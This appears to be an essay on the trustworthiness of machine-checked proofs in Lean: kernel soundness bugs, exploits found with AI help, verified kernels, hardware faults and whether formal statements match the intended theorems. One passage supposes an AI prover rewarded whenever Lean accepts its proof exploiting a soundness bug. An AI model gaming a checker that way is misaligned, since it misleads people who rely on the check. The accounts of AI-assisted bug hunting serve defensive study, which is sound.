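The kernel has a narrow job but must do it correctly, and programmers have found faults in several kernels. Pollack considers it unlikely that a compiler or processor would fail in exactly the way that lets a false theorem pass, and incredible that several unrelated ones would do so together. A mistake in the kernel's source code is more worrying, because changing the compiler or processor doesn't remove it. Lean therefore comes with four additional checkers. Carneiro (2024) describes one of them, Lean4Lean, as the first complete alternative to the official kernel. It is 20–50% slower than that kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A false theorem could pass all of these checkers only if they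 shared a mistake.

Users can also enlarge the trusted base without meaning to. Lean's native evaluation option speeds up long calculations by running a compiled program and accepting its answer as an axiom. Unlike an ordinary proof, one that uses this option depends on Lean's compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text operation whose definition in Lean disagreed with its compiled version. When asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position, the operation should return nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire text. The researchers proved by ordinary means that the piece was empty and by native evaluation that it was not. From that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean accepted the proof.

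The kernel had worked correctly. `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom with `native_decide` in its name, so anyone who ran the command would have known that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

The Lean manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who exploit the system, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For malicious proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a file that contains only the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The tool checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. It builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code.

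### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced a formal proof of the theorem, which a team of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The 13-million-line proof follows the argument of Wiles and Taylor. According to the company's longer account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities during the run but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

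The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only positive whole numbers and basic arithmetic, so a reader who knows Lean can check it in a minute. The one trap is that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that the statement is false without the word "positive", since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

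The proof also contains thousands of definitions from advanced number theory, but none of them appears in the theorem's statement. If the agents had defined a modular form wrongly and completed the proof anyway, they would still have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. False lemmas are similarly harmless. On the last day, an agent acting as a reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would only have wasted time, because the kernel would not have accepted any proof of the lemma. This protection covers only the final theorem. The proof includes restricted versions of famous results by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, and its documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems.

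At about 10 p.m. on 17 August, Prove2Me, the platform on which the agents worked, marked the theorem as proved. Prove2Me checked each theorem separately and assumed the statements its proof used, so two theorems whose proofs relied on each other would both have passed. An agent told staff that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Over the next two days the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on anything except Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, the team ran comparator and nanoda, an independent kernel that the team had modified to run faster, and both accepted the proof.

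A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, or about 560 hours of work for a single core. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his own computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claim about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a 96-core machine, where it compiled. His confirmation therefore depends on a machine that Anthropic provided, but not on Anthropic's report of its own checks.

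People who read only the announcement have checked none of this. They rely on Anthropic's account of what it ran, a supportive quotation from Buzzard that Anthropic chose, and the likelihood that somebody would have complained by now if the published files did not compile. These are good reasons, but they depend on trusting people, as trusting a journal does. Anthropic writes in the announcement that proof assistants demonstrate correctness "beyond a doubt", which is too strong even for someone who has run the check. Readers also know that experts have accepted Wiles's published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 1995, but for a new theorem proved by an AI system, they may have only the report of a successful check.

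### What a derivation shows about truth

Buzzard wrote that the formal proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Lean has three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick a member of any nonempty collection. The third is used when grouping objects, and makes objects in the same group equal. Lean also relies on the rules of its type theory, which cover much of what other systems state as axioms. So even when `#print axioms` reports that 1 + 1 = 2 depends on no axioms, the theorem still depends on those rules.

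A derivation shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but nobody can prove all the axioms without assuming something else. *Proofs and Guarantees*, an essay in Scientific American, considers two reasons to believe the axioms anyway. They may be self-evident, or people may believe them because their consequences include what people already accept, as with the principles of physics. Someone could avoid the issue by believing only that the axioms imply the theorem. The essay calls this nearly absurd for 2 + 3 = 5, since nobody is undecided about the sum. The position is more reasonable for theorems about enormous infinite sets, where people have few independent beliefs to test the axioms against.

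Axioms that looked self-evident have led to contradictions. In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from pure logic, in a formal system with every step written out. In effect, his system allowed any condition to define a set. In 1901 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition and so is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition and so is a member. Either way there is a contradiction.

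A system that proves a contradiction can prove every statement. Suppose that it proves both A and "not A", and let B be any statement. A implies "A or B", which together with "not A" implies B. Frege's system was inconsistent, so even a flawless kernel for it would have accepted a derivation of 1 = 2. Most of his work on arithmetic survived, though, because later logicians showed that it needs only a weaker principle, which is consistent if standard theories of arithmetic are.

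Hales describes the two repairs that mathematicians made in the following decade. Under Ernst Zermelo's axioms for sets, a condition can only select members from a set that already exists. Given a set A, one can form the set R of members of A that are not members of themselves. If R were in A, Russell's contradiction would return, so R is not in A. Russell's repair was type theory, in which the phrase "a member of itself" is ungrammatical. Lean uses a descendant of Russell's theory, and most mathematicians work with a descendant of Zermelo's axioms called ZFC.

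In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to express ZFC in the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and how to express a version of that type theory in ZFC with added inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove they exist. A contradiction in either system would translate into a contradiction in the other, so anyone who already trusts set theory with these additions has no separate reason to worry that the type theory is inconsistent. For the same reason, the two theories don't provide independent grounds for confidence.

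### Whether the axioms are consistent

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. So if Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove this in Lean without an extra assumption.

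Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives no reason to think that the axioms are inconsistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem allows consistency proofs that use principles from outside the system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent. He used very elementary methods plus one principle that goes beyond Peano arithmetic, so his proof helps only those who accept that principle. Gödel's theorem also allows a proof that a kernel applies its rules correctly. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean partly to make such a proof possible, and the proof could succeed without showing that the rules are consistent.

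If Lean's logic is consistent and the derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, the theorem is true, whatever someone thinks of the axiom of choice or inaccessible cardinals. If the theorem were false, there would be positive integers with x^n + y^n = z^n for some n > 2, and Lean could confirm the equation by calculation, so it would prove both the theorem and its negation. The twin prime conjecture is different because no finite calculation could refute it, so consistent axioms could in principle prove it even if it were false.

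The main evidence for consistency is that mathematicians have used axioms of Zermelo's kind since 1908 without finding a contradiction. This record carries some weight because people have found several contradictions in other systems quickly. Russell found one in Frege's system within about nine years of the first volume of Frege's work. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory in which the collection of all types was itself a type, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it within about a year. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt suggested an extremely strong axiom about infinite sets, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen showed that it contradicts ZFC. A contradiction in ZFC would have to be much harder to find than these. The comparison is biased, because it includes only contradictions that people found, and it cannot give a probability that ZFC is consistent. Doubt about the axioms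 affects handwritten proofs as much as formal ones, and checking a proof with another kernel does not reduce it.

A few eminent mathematicians have thought the evidence for consistency weak. In a 2010 lecture, Voevodsky urged mathematicians to take seriously the possibility that even Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Gentzen's proof of its consistency did not persuade him, and he suggested that mathematicians could work in an inconsistent system if they could tell which of its proofs were reliable. Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Voevodsky spent much of his remaining career, until his death in 2017, on a new foundation based on type theory. His own argument for its consistency assumed ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

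Edward Nelson of Princeton objected to the principle of induction, which proves a claim for all whole numbers by showing that it holds for 0 and that, if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. He thought this assumes that the whole numbers form a completed collection, which nobody has justified. In September 2011 he announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found a mistake in it, and Nelson withdrew the claim within a week. He continued to doubt arithmetic until he died in 2014, but never derived a contradiction from it.

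## Errors in the checking software and hardware

Even if a proof assistant's axioms are consistent, its kernel may accept a derivation of something false because its programmers made a mistake in implementing the rules. Programmers call this a soundness bug. They usually demonstrate one by deriving `False`, Lean's name for a statement that implies every other statement and has no proof in a consistent system.

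The developers of Rocq keep a public list of critical bugs, and regular reports of such bugs were one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended to make it faster, and in doing so they introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro found one of them while trying to prove that his own checker, Lean4Lean, follows Lean's rules.

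Carneiro concludes that it is not enough for developers to see an older system's mistakes and resolve to do better. He says they need a process that prevents or corrects mistakes, such as testing, independent reimplementation or formal verification. He thinks testing helps least with soundness bugs, because they usually occur in cases the developer never considered and so never tested.

In 2026 people began to use AI systems to look for these cases. In March the computer scientist Tristan Stérin reported that a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. The search had produced none in Lean's official kernel. By late August, Lean's developers had fixed eight soundness bugs in Lean.

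### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. If the number is even, the procedure halves it, and if it is odd, the procedure triples it and adds 1. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no counterexample and instead exploited a soundness bug, which Kumar could also have used to prove the conjecture true. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof, and it contained no `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step. Another sudden refutation was not absurd at the time, because Alpöge had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian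 conjecture six days earlier.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explained the bug a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). His explanation concerns inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the number after another natural number. An inductive type is nested if it uses itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees.

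To handle a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type with the inner part written out. The inner type can have parameters, as "list of trees" has the parameter "trees". If a parameter appeared nowhere in the inner type's own parts, it was missing from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. That parameter could therefore contain an expression that broke the typing rules, which could be used to derive `False`. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source code would have rejected the expression, so the proof included a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

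Nanoda did check that position, but an older version had an unrelated fault. A projection is an expression that extracts one component of an object, such as the first coordinate of a point, and it names the object's type. The older version did not verify this name. Jeremy Chen had reported the fault, and the current version no longer had it. In Kumar's proof, the official kernel skipped an expression that the older nanoda checked but wrongly accepted.

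Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two faults were found within days of each other, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both were found then because AI models had become good enough to find such bugs.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short derivation of `False` and reported it. The developers proposed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a proof exploiting the bug could pass even comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for proofs from untrusted sources.

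The mistake was easy to notice because readers had good reason to doubt a sudden disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture. A false proof of a plausible, obscure lemma might have gone unexamined.

### The faults found in August

Patrick Hulin had already found a different soundness bug in Lean's kernel, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed it on 22 July and played it down in the release notes. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

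After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to help Lean's developers search for more faults. The developers sorted the results by severity. Lean's notes for 10 August list some soundness bugs that comparator would have stopped, one that could get past comparator, and some harmless mistakes. De Moura reported that nanoda caught all the faults Selsam had found by the beginning of August.

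On 21 August the developers fixed three more ways to derive `False`, and this time nanoda had accepted one of the false proofs.

| Fixed on | Where the fault was | Whether nanoda accepted the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Unchecked parameters in nested types | The older version did, because of its own fault |
| 10 August | Several places, including the handling of type levels | No |
| 21 August | Stored results of earlier comparisons | No |
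| 21 August | The test for whether an expression is a statement | Yes |
| 21 August | The count of how many places use an object in memory | No |

The fault in the stored comparisons was subtle. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same result. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons and combined them, so if A matched B and B matched C, it treated A and C as matching. This inference is valid, but it meant that the kernel could reject a comparison and then accept the same one after two others had succeeded. Lean's notes describe how an input could exploit this inconsistency to create a rule that disagreed with its own type, and from that derive `False`.

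The fault that nanoda shared concerned extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so if people could extract 0 from one and 1 from the other, they could conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel has a guard against this, which applies only when the expression in question is a statement. When the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a statement, it treated the expression as not being one and skipped the guard, instead of rejecting the expression.

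The last fault in the table was in Lean's runtime, which is separate from the kernel's own code and manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts how many places are using each object and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could push a count past the largest number it could hold. The kernel could then read memory that now held something else. Nanoda doesn't use this runtime, so it was unaffected.

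Lean's developers also stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because errors in them could in rare cases make Lean accept false results. Trail of Bits used another fault outside the kernel to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to the one released on 21 August.

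According to Lean's September summary, all three ways to prove `False` fixed in August require a deliberately constructed input. They are unlikely to affect people who check only their own work.

None of this is evidence that Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, contains false theorems. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers against each other, listed 36 checkers, and 25 of them, including the corrected official kernel, accepted all of Mathlib. A bug in a checker differs from a gap in a published paper because people can rerun the old proofs through the corrected software.

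### Whether a second checker helps

Lean stores its derivations so that independent programs can check them, and the Collatz episode looked like a test of that policy. Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the policy had failed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and this time nanoda had also accepted the invalid proof. He compared stored derivations to a spare car that someone tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that doesn't start when it is needed.

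Paulson also blamed the failure on storing derivations. In his view, the type theories that do this seem to need a large kernel with built-in support for complicated features such as inductive types and recursion. Isabelle and the HOL systems construct these features outside the kernel from a few basic principles. This takes more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction, because every step still has to pass through the small kernel. Paulson recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, but acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and could find another at any time.

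De Moura drew the opposite conclusion from the same episode. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof had needed a bug in each of two programs. The Collatz proof is weak support for this, because it did pass both programs. Someone who knows of a fault in each checker may be able to write a single proof that exploits both.

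The later faults support de Moura better. One fault fixed on 10 August could let a false theorem past comparator when comparator ran only the official kernel, but nanoda rejected the theorem. Nanoda also blocked two of the three routes that the developers closed on 21 August. Strictly, this doesn't refute Paulson's claim, since nobody discovered these faults by running nanoda. Selsam's models found them by attacking the official kernel, and the tests on nanoda only showed that it would have stopped the attacks. But what a second checker would stop matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a theorem, even if that checker has never been the first to reveal a bug.

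This protection is limited, since Nanoda did not block the remaining route. Nanoda's author wrote it independently, but it had the same mistake as the official kernel. Lean4Lean probably did not have that mistake, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation" because Carneiro derived it from the official kernel. Lean4Lean did share the fault behind the Collatz proof. Separate authorship therefore makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out, and a checker derived from another can still lack some of its mistakes.

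In late November the Arena's suite included 97 invalid proofs. Of the 36 checkers, 9 accepted at least one, and 27 accepted none, though some of the 27 declined to process a few. Six checkers made the same mistake, accepting an invalid proof that involves nested inductive types, but these six include two pairs of variants that probably share code. A perfect score mainly shows that a checker does not repeat known mistakes, because the suite is public and developers can correct their programs until they pass it.

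The recorded errors fit Paulson's diagnosis well. Carneiro lists arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections as features the developers added to Lean 4's kernel for speed. The Collatz proof relied on a fault in nested inductive types, the proof that nanoda also accepted relied on a fault involving projections, and the old GMP versions made mistakes in arithmetic. Lean's developers seem to accept part of the criticism, since one of them, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels.

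However, the small kernels that Paulson prefers are vulnerable to a dishonest author because the user's programs and the kernel usually run in the same process. Someone else can check a stored derivation in a separate process, without running the author's programs. This is worth the extra storage when the proof comes from a stranger or an AI system. Paulson's objection to the extra storage is more persuasive when mathematicians are checking their own work.

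### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Another kernel may have mistakes of its own. The alternative is to prove that a kernel has no mistakes. MetaRocq is a project of this kind for Rocq, and Paulson mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. In October 2026, Lean's developers added two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean, with a proof, also in Lean, that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which assigns a set to each type so that the rules of the logic hold. The model assigns the empty set to `False`. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept one.

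Con-leche's correctness proof rules out programming mistakes of the kind that Kumar and Selsam exploited in Lean's official kernel. Con-leche isn't slower as a result, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib. The guarantee depends on the consistency of the set theory used in the proof and on the official kernel, which checked the proof.

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime, such as the one in the memory counts, could still make con-leche accept something false. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. For compiler faults to let a false proof pass both checkers, Lean's compiler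 and Rust's would now both have to fail on that proof.

The developers also expect Carneiro to complete the verification of Lean4Lean within a few months. In August that checker still shared the bug in nested types, because its correctness proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that anyone trying to finish that part of the proof would have found the bug.

### Whether the verification is circular

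Con-leche's consistency proof is only as reliable as the official kernel that accepted it, and that kernel had more than one soundness bug during the summer. Con-leche's agreement with the official kernel is in turn a reason to trust that kernel. This would be circular if there were no other reason to trust either one, but con-leche also came with readable code, a written explanation of the proof idea and an expert supervisor, and the official kernel has been used for years.

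The attempt to prove a kernel correct can also fail, and usually would if the kernel had a bug. To see how much this adds, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kernel has a soundness bug. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 1% chance that the official kernel would nonetheless accept a supposed proof of its consistency, and that a sound kernel always gets a valid proof. Once the official kernel has accepted the proof, the chance of a bug in the new kernel is

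(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%, roughly a ninetieth of what it was. For the verification to mislead anyone, the official kernel must have a bug and the faulty proof must also make use of it.

The 1% figure is reasonable for an author who makes honest mistakes, since these would hit a kernel bug only by chance, but too low for an author who was looking for a bug. If a determined author could get a false consistency proof accepted half the time, the proof's acceptance would lower the chance of a bug only from 10% to 5.3%. Since AI models wrote con-leche's proof, Breitner's supervision matters, and so does checking the proof with other programs. The Arena's suite includes a 669-megabyte valid proof named con-leche, presumably the consistency proof, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it. Con-leche is one of the 27, but its acceptance adds little evidence, since a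 kernel with a bug might also accept a proof of its own soundness.

One can then ask who verified the program that verified con-leche, and so on. Like Hume's series of doubts, this regress has no natural last step. But the later steps need not reduce confidence much, because they depend on the same few things as the first step, mainly the official kernel, a compiler, some hardware and a set theory. Checking the proof in other ways reduces the risk from the kernel, the compiler and the hardware. It doesn't reduce the risk that the set theory is inconsistent, because the consistency theorem assumes that theory, and it doesn't show that the theorem states the right property.

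### Memory errors and faulty processors

A correct program can still give a wrong answer if a hardware error occurs. Charged particles from cosmic rays and other sources sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A famous calculation about E8, an exceptionally complicated structure in the theory of symmetry, took 77 hours and 64 gigabytes of memory. Hales estimated that about 40 memory errors would occur during it. A repeat of the calculation gave identical results.

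If one in ten of the errors had spoiled the result, an average run would have contained four harmful errors, and the chance of a run with none would have been about 2%. Two spoiled runs would almost certainly have given different results, but these two agreed, so either the true error rate was much lower than the estimate or nearly all the errors were harmless. Flipped bits often land in memory that the program isn't using, and many large computers have memory that corrects single flipped bits automatically.

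Hales's figures amount to one error per hour for every 123 gigabytes of memory in use. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes nearly six hours to build on a machine with 512 gigabytes. At Hales's rate, each build would have about 24 errors if the program used all the memory and the hardware corrected nothing. Several people have built the proof on different machines with the same result.

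Random errors tend to be harmless when the derivation being checked is valid. If a bit flips during the check, the kernel will probably crash or reject the derivation, and the user runs the check again. A flip can let a false theorem pass only if the derivation is already wrong and the flip affects the step that the kernel would have rejected.

Processor faults are harder to deal with because they can recur. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes computed wrong answers without warning, although they had passed the manufacturer's tests. A larger survey of more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba, published in 2023, found such faults in about 3.6 of every 10,000.

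Repeating a calculation on the same faulty core may repeat the mistake. In one of Google's cases, a core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own error when decrypting, so a test on that core showed no error. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish. The remedy is to repeat the calculation on a different processor. At Alibaba's rate, two processors chosen at random would both be faulty about once in eight million times, and both would also have to produce the same wrong answer for the error to go unnoticed. For proofs that people have rebuilt on many computers, hardware errors are therefore a much smaller worry than a mistake in the kernel's source code.

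### Provers that search for bugs

Most of these estimates assume that faults will not coincide by accident. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematician who wants a correct proof but sometimes makes mistakes. If her argument has a gap, she has no reason to fill it by sending a nested inductive type with an ill-typed parameter directly to the kernel. The kernel rejects almost all the kinds of mistakes she makes.

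Any fault in the kernel can matter when a person or AI system searches for any input the kernel will accept, even if honest users would rarely encounter that fault. The prover need not intend to deceive anyone. If an AI system receives a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof, and the theorem is false or very hard to prove, exploiting a soundness bug may be the easiest way to get the reward.

Years of trouble-free use by honest users are weak evidence that a kernel has no bugs for a prover to find by searching. Suppose a kernel has a bug that one honest project in a billion would trigger. After 100,000 honest projects, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody has met the bug. Without the bug the chance would be 100%, so the clean record is almost no evidence about whether the bug exists. This hardly matters to the next honest user, whose risk is one in a billion, but it matters to someone judging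 a proof from a prover that searches for bugs.

A failed search for bugs is better evidence that there are none. If a searcher would find an existing bug 80% of the time, finding nothing multiplies the odds that there isn't one by five. That percentage depends on the searcher. Stérin's search found nothing in Lean's official kernel in March, although an advisory by the security company VulnCheck lists every version before the July fix as affected by the Collatz bug. Four months later, people using other models found one bug after another. No known bugs remained in October, but stronger models may find some that the earlier searches missed.

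Some people suggested removing the feature that lets users send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel itself has to reject bad input, however it arrives. He considers it safest to run the kernel in its own process.

Lean's developers have since made it easier to check proofs with several kernels. The single command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project in a sandbox with the official kernel, nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree.

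This approach works for Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, but de Moura says it does not scale to the largest new projects. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long, another project has more than 50 million lines, and some people in the Lean community propose libraries of more than a billion. Independent checkers will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed, which Lean's developers are working on. Until they succeed, people may have to accept some of the longest machine-checked proofs with fewer independent checks than much shorter ones.

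## Whether the formal statement says what people think it says

Even a faultless kernel would certify only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement, with all its definitions, matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind (its statement fidelity), and they can get this wrong.

On his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives this line of Lean, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

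```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is stated in Lean as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n is different from c^n. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, but Lean compiles it anyway, since a statement need not be true to be well formed. The mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and look for the reason. A mistake that leaves the statement true but easier to prove won't be noticed this way, because the proof can succeed.

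*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede 2026) describes an early formal proof of quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle that mistakenly defined "prime" in a way no number satisfied. If there are no primes, any claim about all primes is true, including that they are all even and that they are all odd. The formal proof followed the usual argument, and Isabelle correctly accepted it, but it established nothing about 2, 3, 5 and the other actual primes.

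A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than readers assume. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture concerns the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r, which is the share of the ball's volume that the spheres fill. The theorem says that this density is at most

π/√18 + c/r

where π/√18 is about 0.7405, the density of the grocer's pyramid, and c/r allows for effects at the edge of the ball. In the formal statement, every packing has some constant c for which the bound holds at every radius. A reader might think that one constant works for every packing, but "every lock has a key that opens it" does not mean that one key opens every lock. The formal statement leaves room for a packing with a density of 0.75 in a ball of radius 1,000, because c could be 10 for that packing. It also leaves room for another with the same density in a ball of radius one million, where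 c could be 10,000.

Hales's team knowingly chose the weaker version, writing in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that a small constant works for every packing but that they had not formalized this. The weaker version is enough for the Kepler conjecture, which is about packings of all of space, because c/r shrinks to zero for each packing as the ball grows. But it is not enough for working out how many spheres fit in a container. In *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"* (2017), Scharf worked through Hales's argument to calculate a constant that does not depend on the packing.

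### How much people have to read

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released formal proofs of ten results in mathematics and computer science. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, at 55.6 kilobytes. A person who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read about a quarter of one per cent of the code.

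Those files are harder to read than their length suggests. They contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions that are not in Mathlib. A result on Ramsey numbers needs only three new definitions, but one on spherical codes, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, needs 60. A result about the difficulty of a computing problem comes with its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare every definition with the standard one. OpenAI's records list the work as reviewed by AI agents, but people may also have read the statements.

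Some theorems need many more definitions. Mathematicians can break finite groups down into simple groups, much as they break whole numbers down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups says that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages and was written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, which AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote in 24 days. According to Buzzard, the meaning of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Axiom's definitions of them carefully. He also mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem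 in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

Sometimes the Lean code that comes with a paper does not cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of these (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

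A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the code protected the papers that had it. Three retractions among about 430 papers is a rate of 0.7%. At that rate, there would be a 13% chance of no retractions among the 290 papers with code even if the code made no difference. The three retractions also came from the same error, so they amount to little more than one case.

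Meta had less success with whole textbooks. In spring 2026 it announced that it had translated 26 of them into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, quote several Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful.

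### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten August results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Every group has an associated object called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same one. Connes conjectured that a countable group that meets two conditions never shares its algebra with a different group.

A group is ICC if it is infinite and every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite. The conjugacy class of an element g is the set of all elements hgh⁻¹, where h is any element of the group. The other condition, property (T), is a kind of rigidity. Suppose a group with property (T) acts by rotations on a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. If it moves some unit vectors by arbitrarily small amounts, it must leave some non-zero vector fixed.

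OpenAI constructed infinitely many different groups with the same algebra and gave a Lean proof that they meet both conditions. Within a day someone published a critique and claimed to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and found that it fails in two independent ways. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon in September, ends "The conjecture remains open." An OpenAI mathematician publicly rejected the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. They also questioned its origin, because the text looked machine-generated and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. In late August Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved. As far as they could tell, no specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and reported what it meant.

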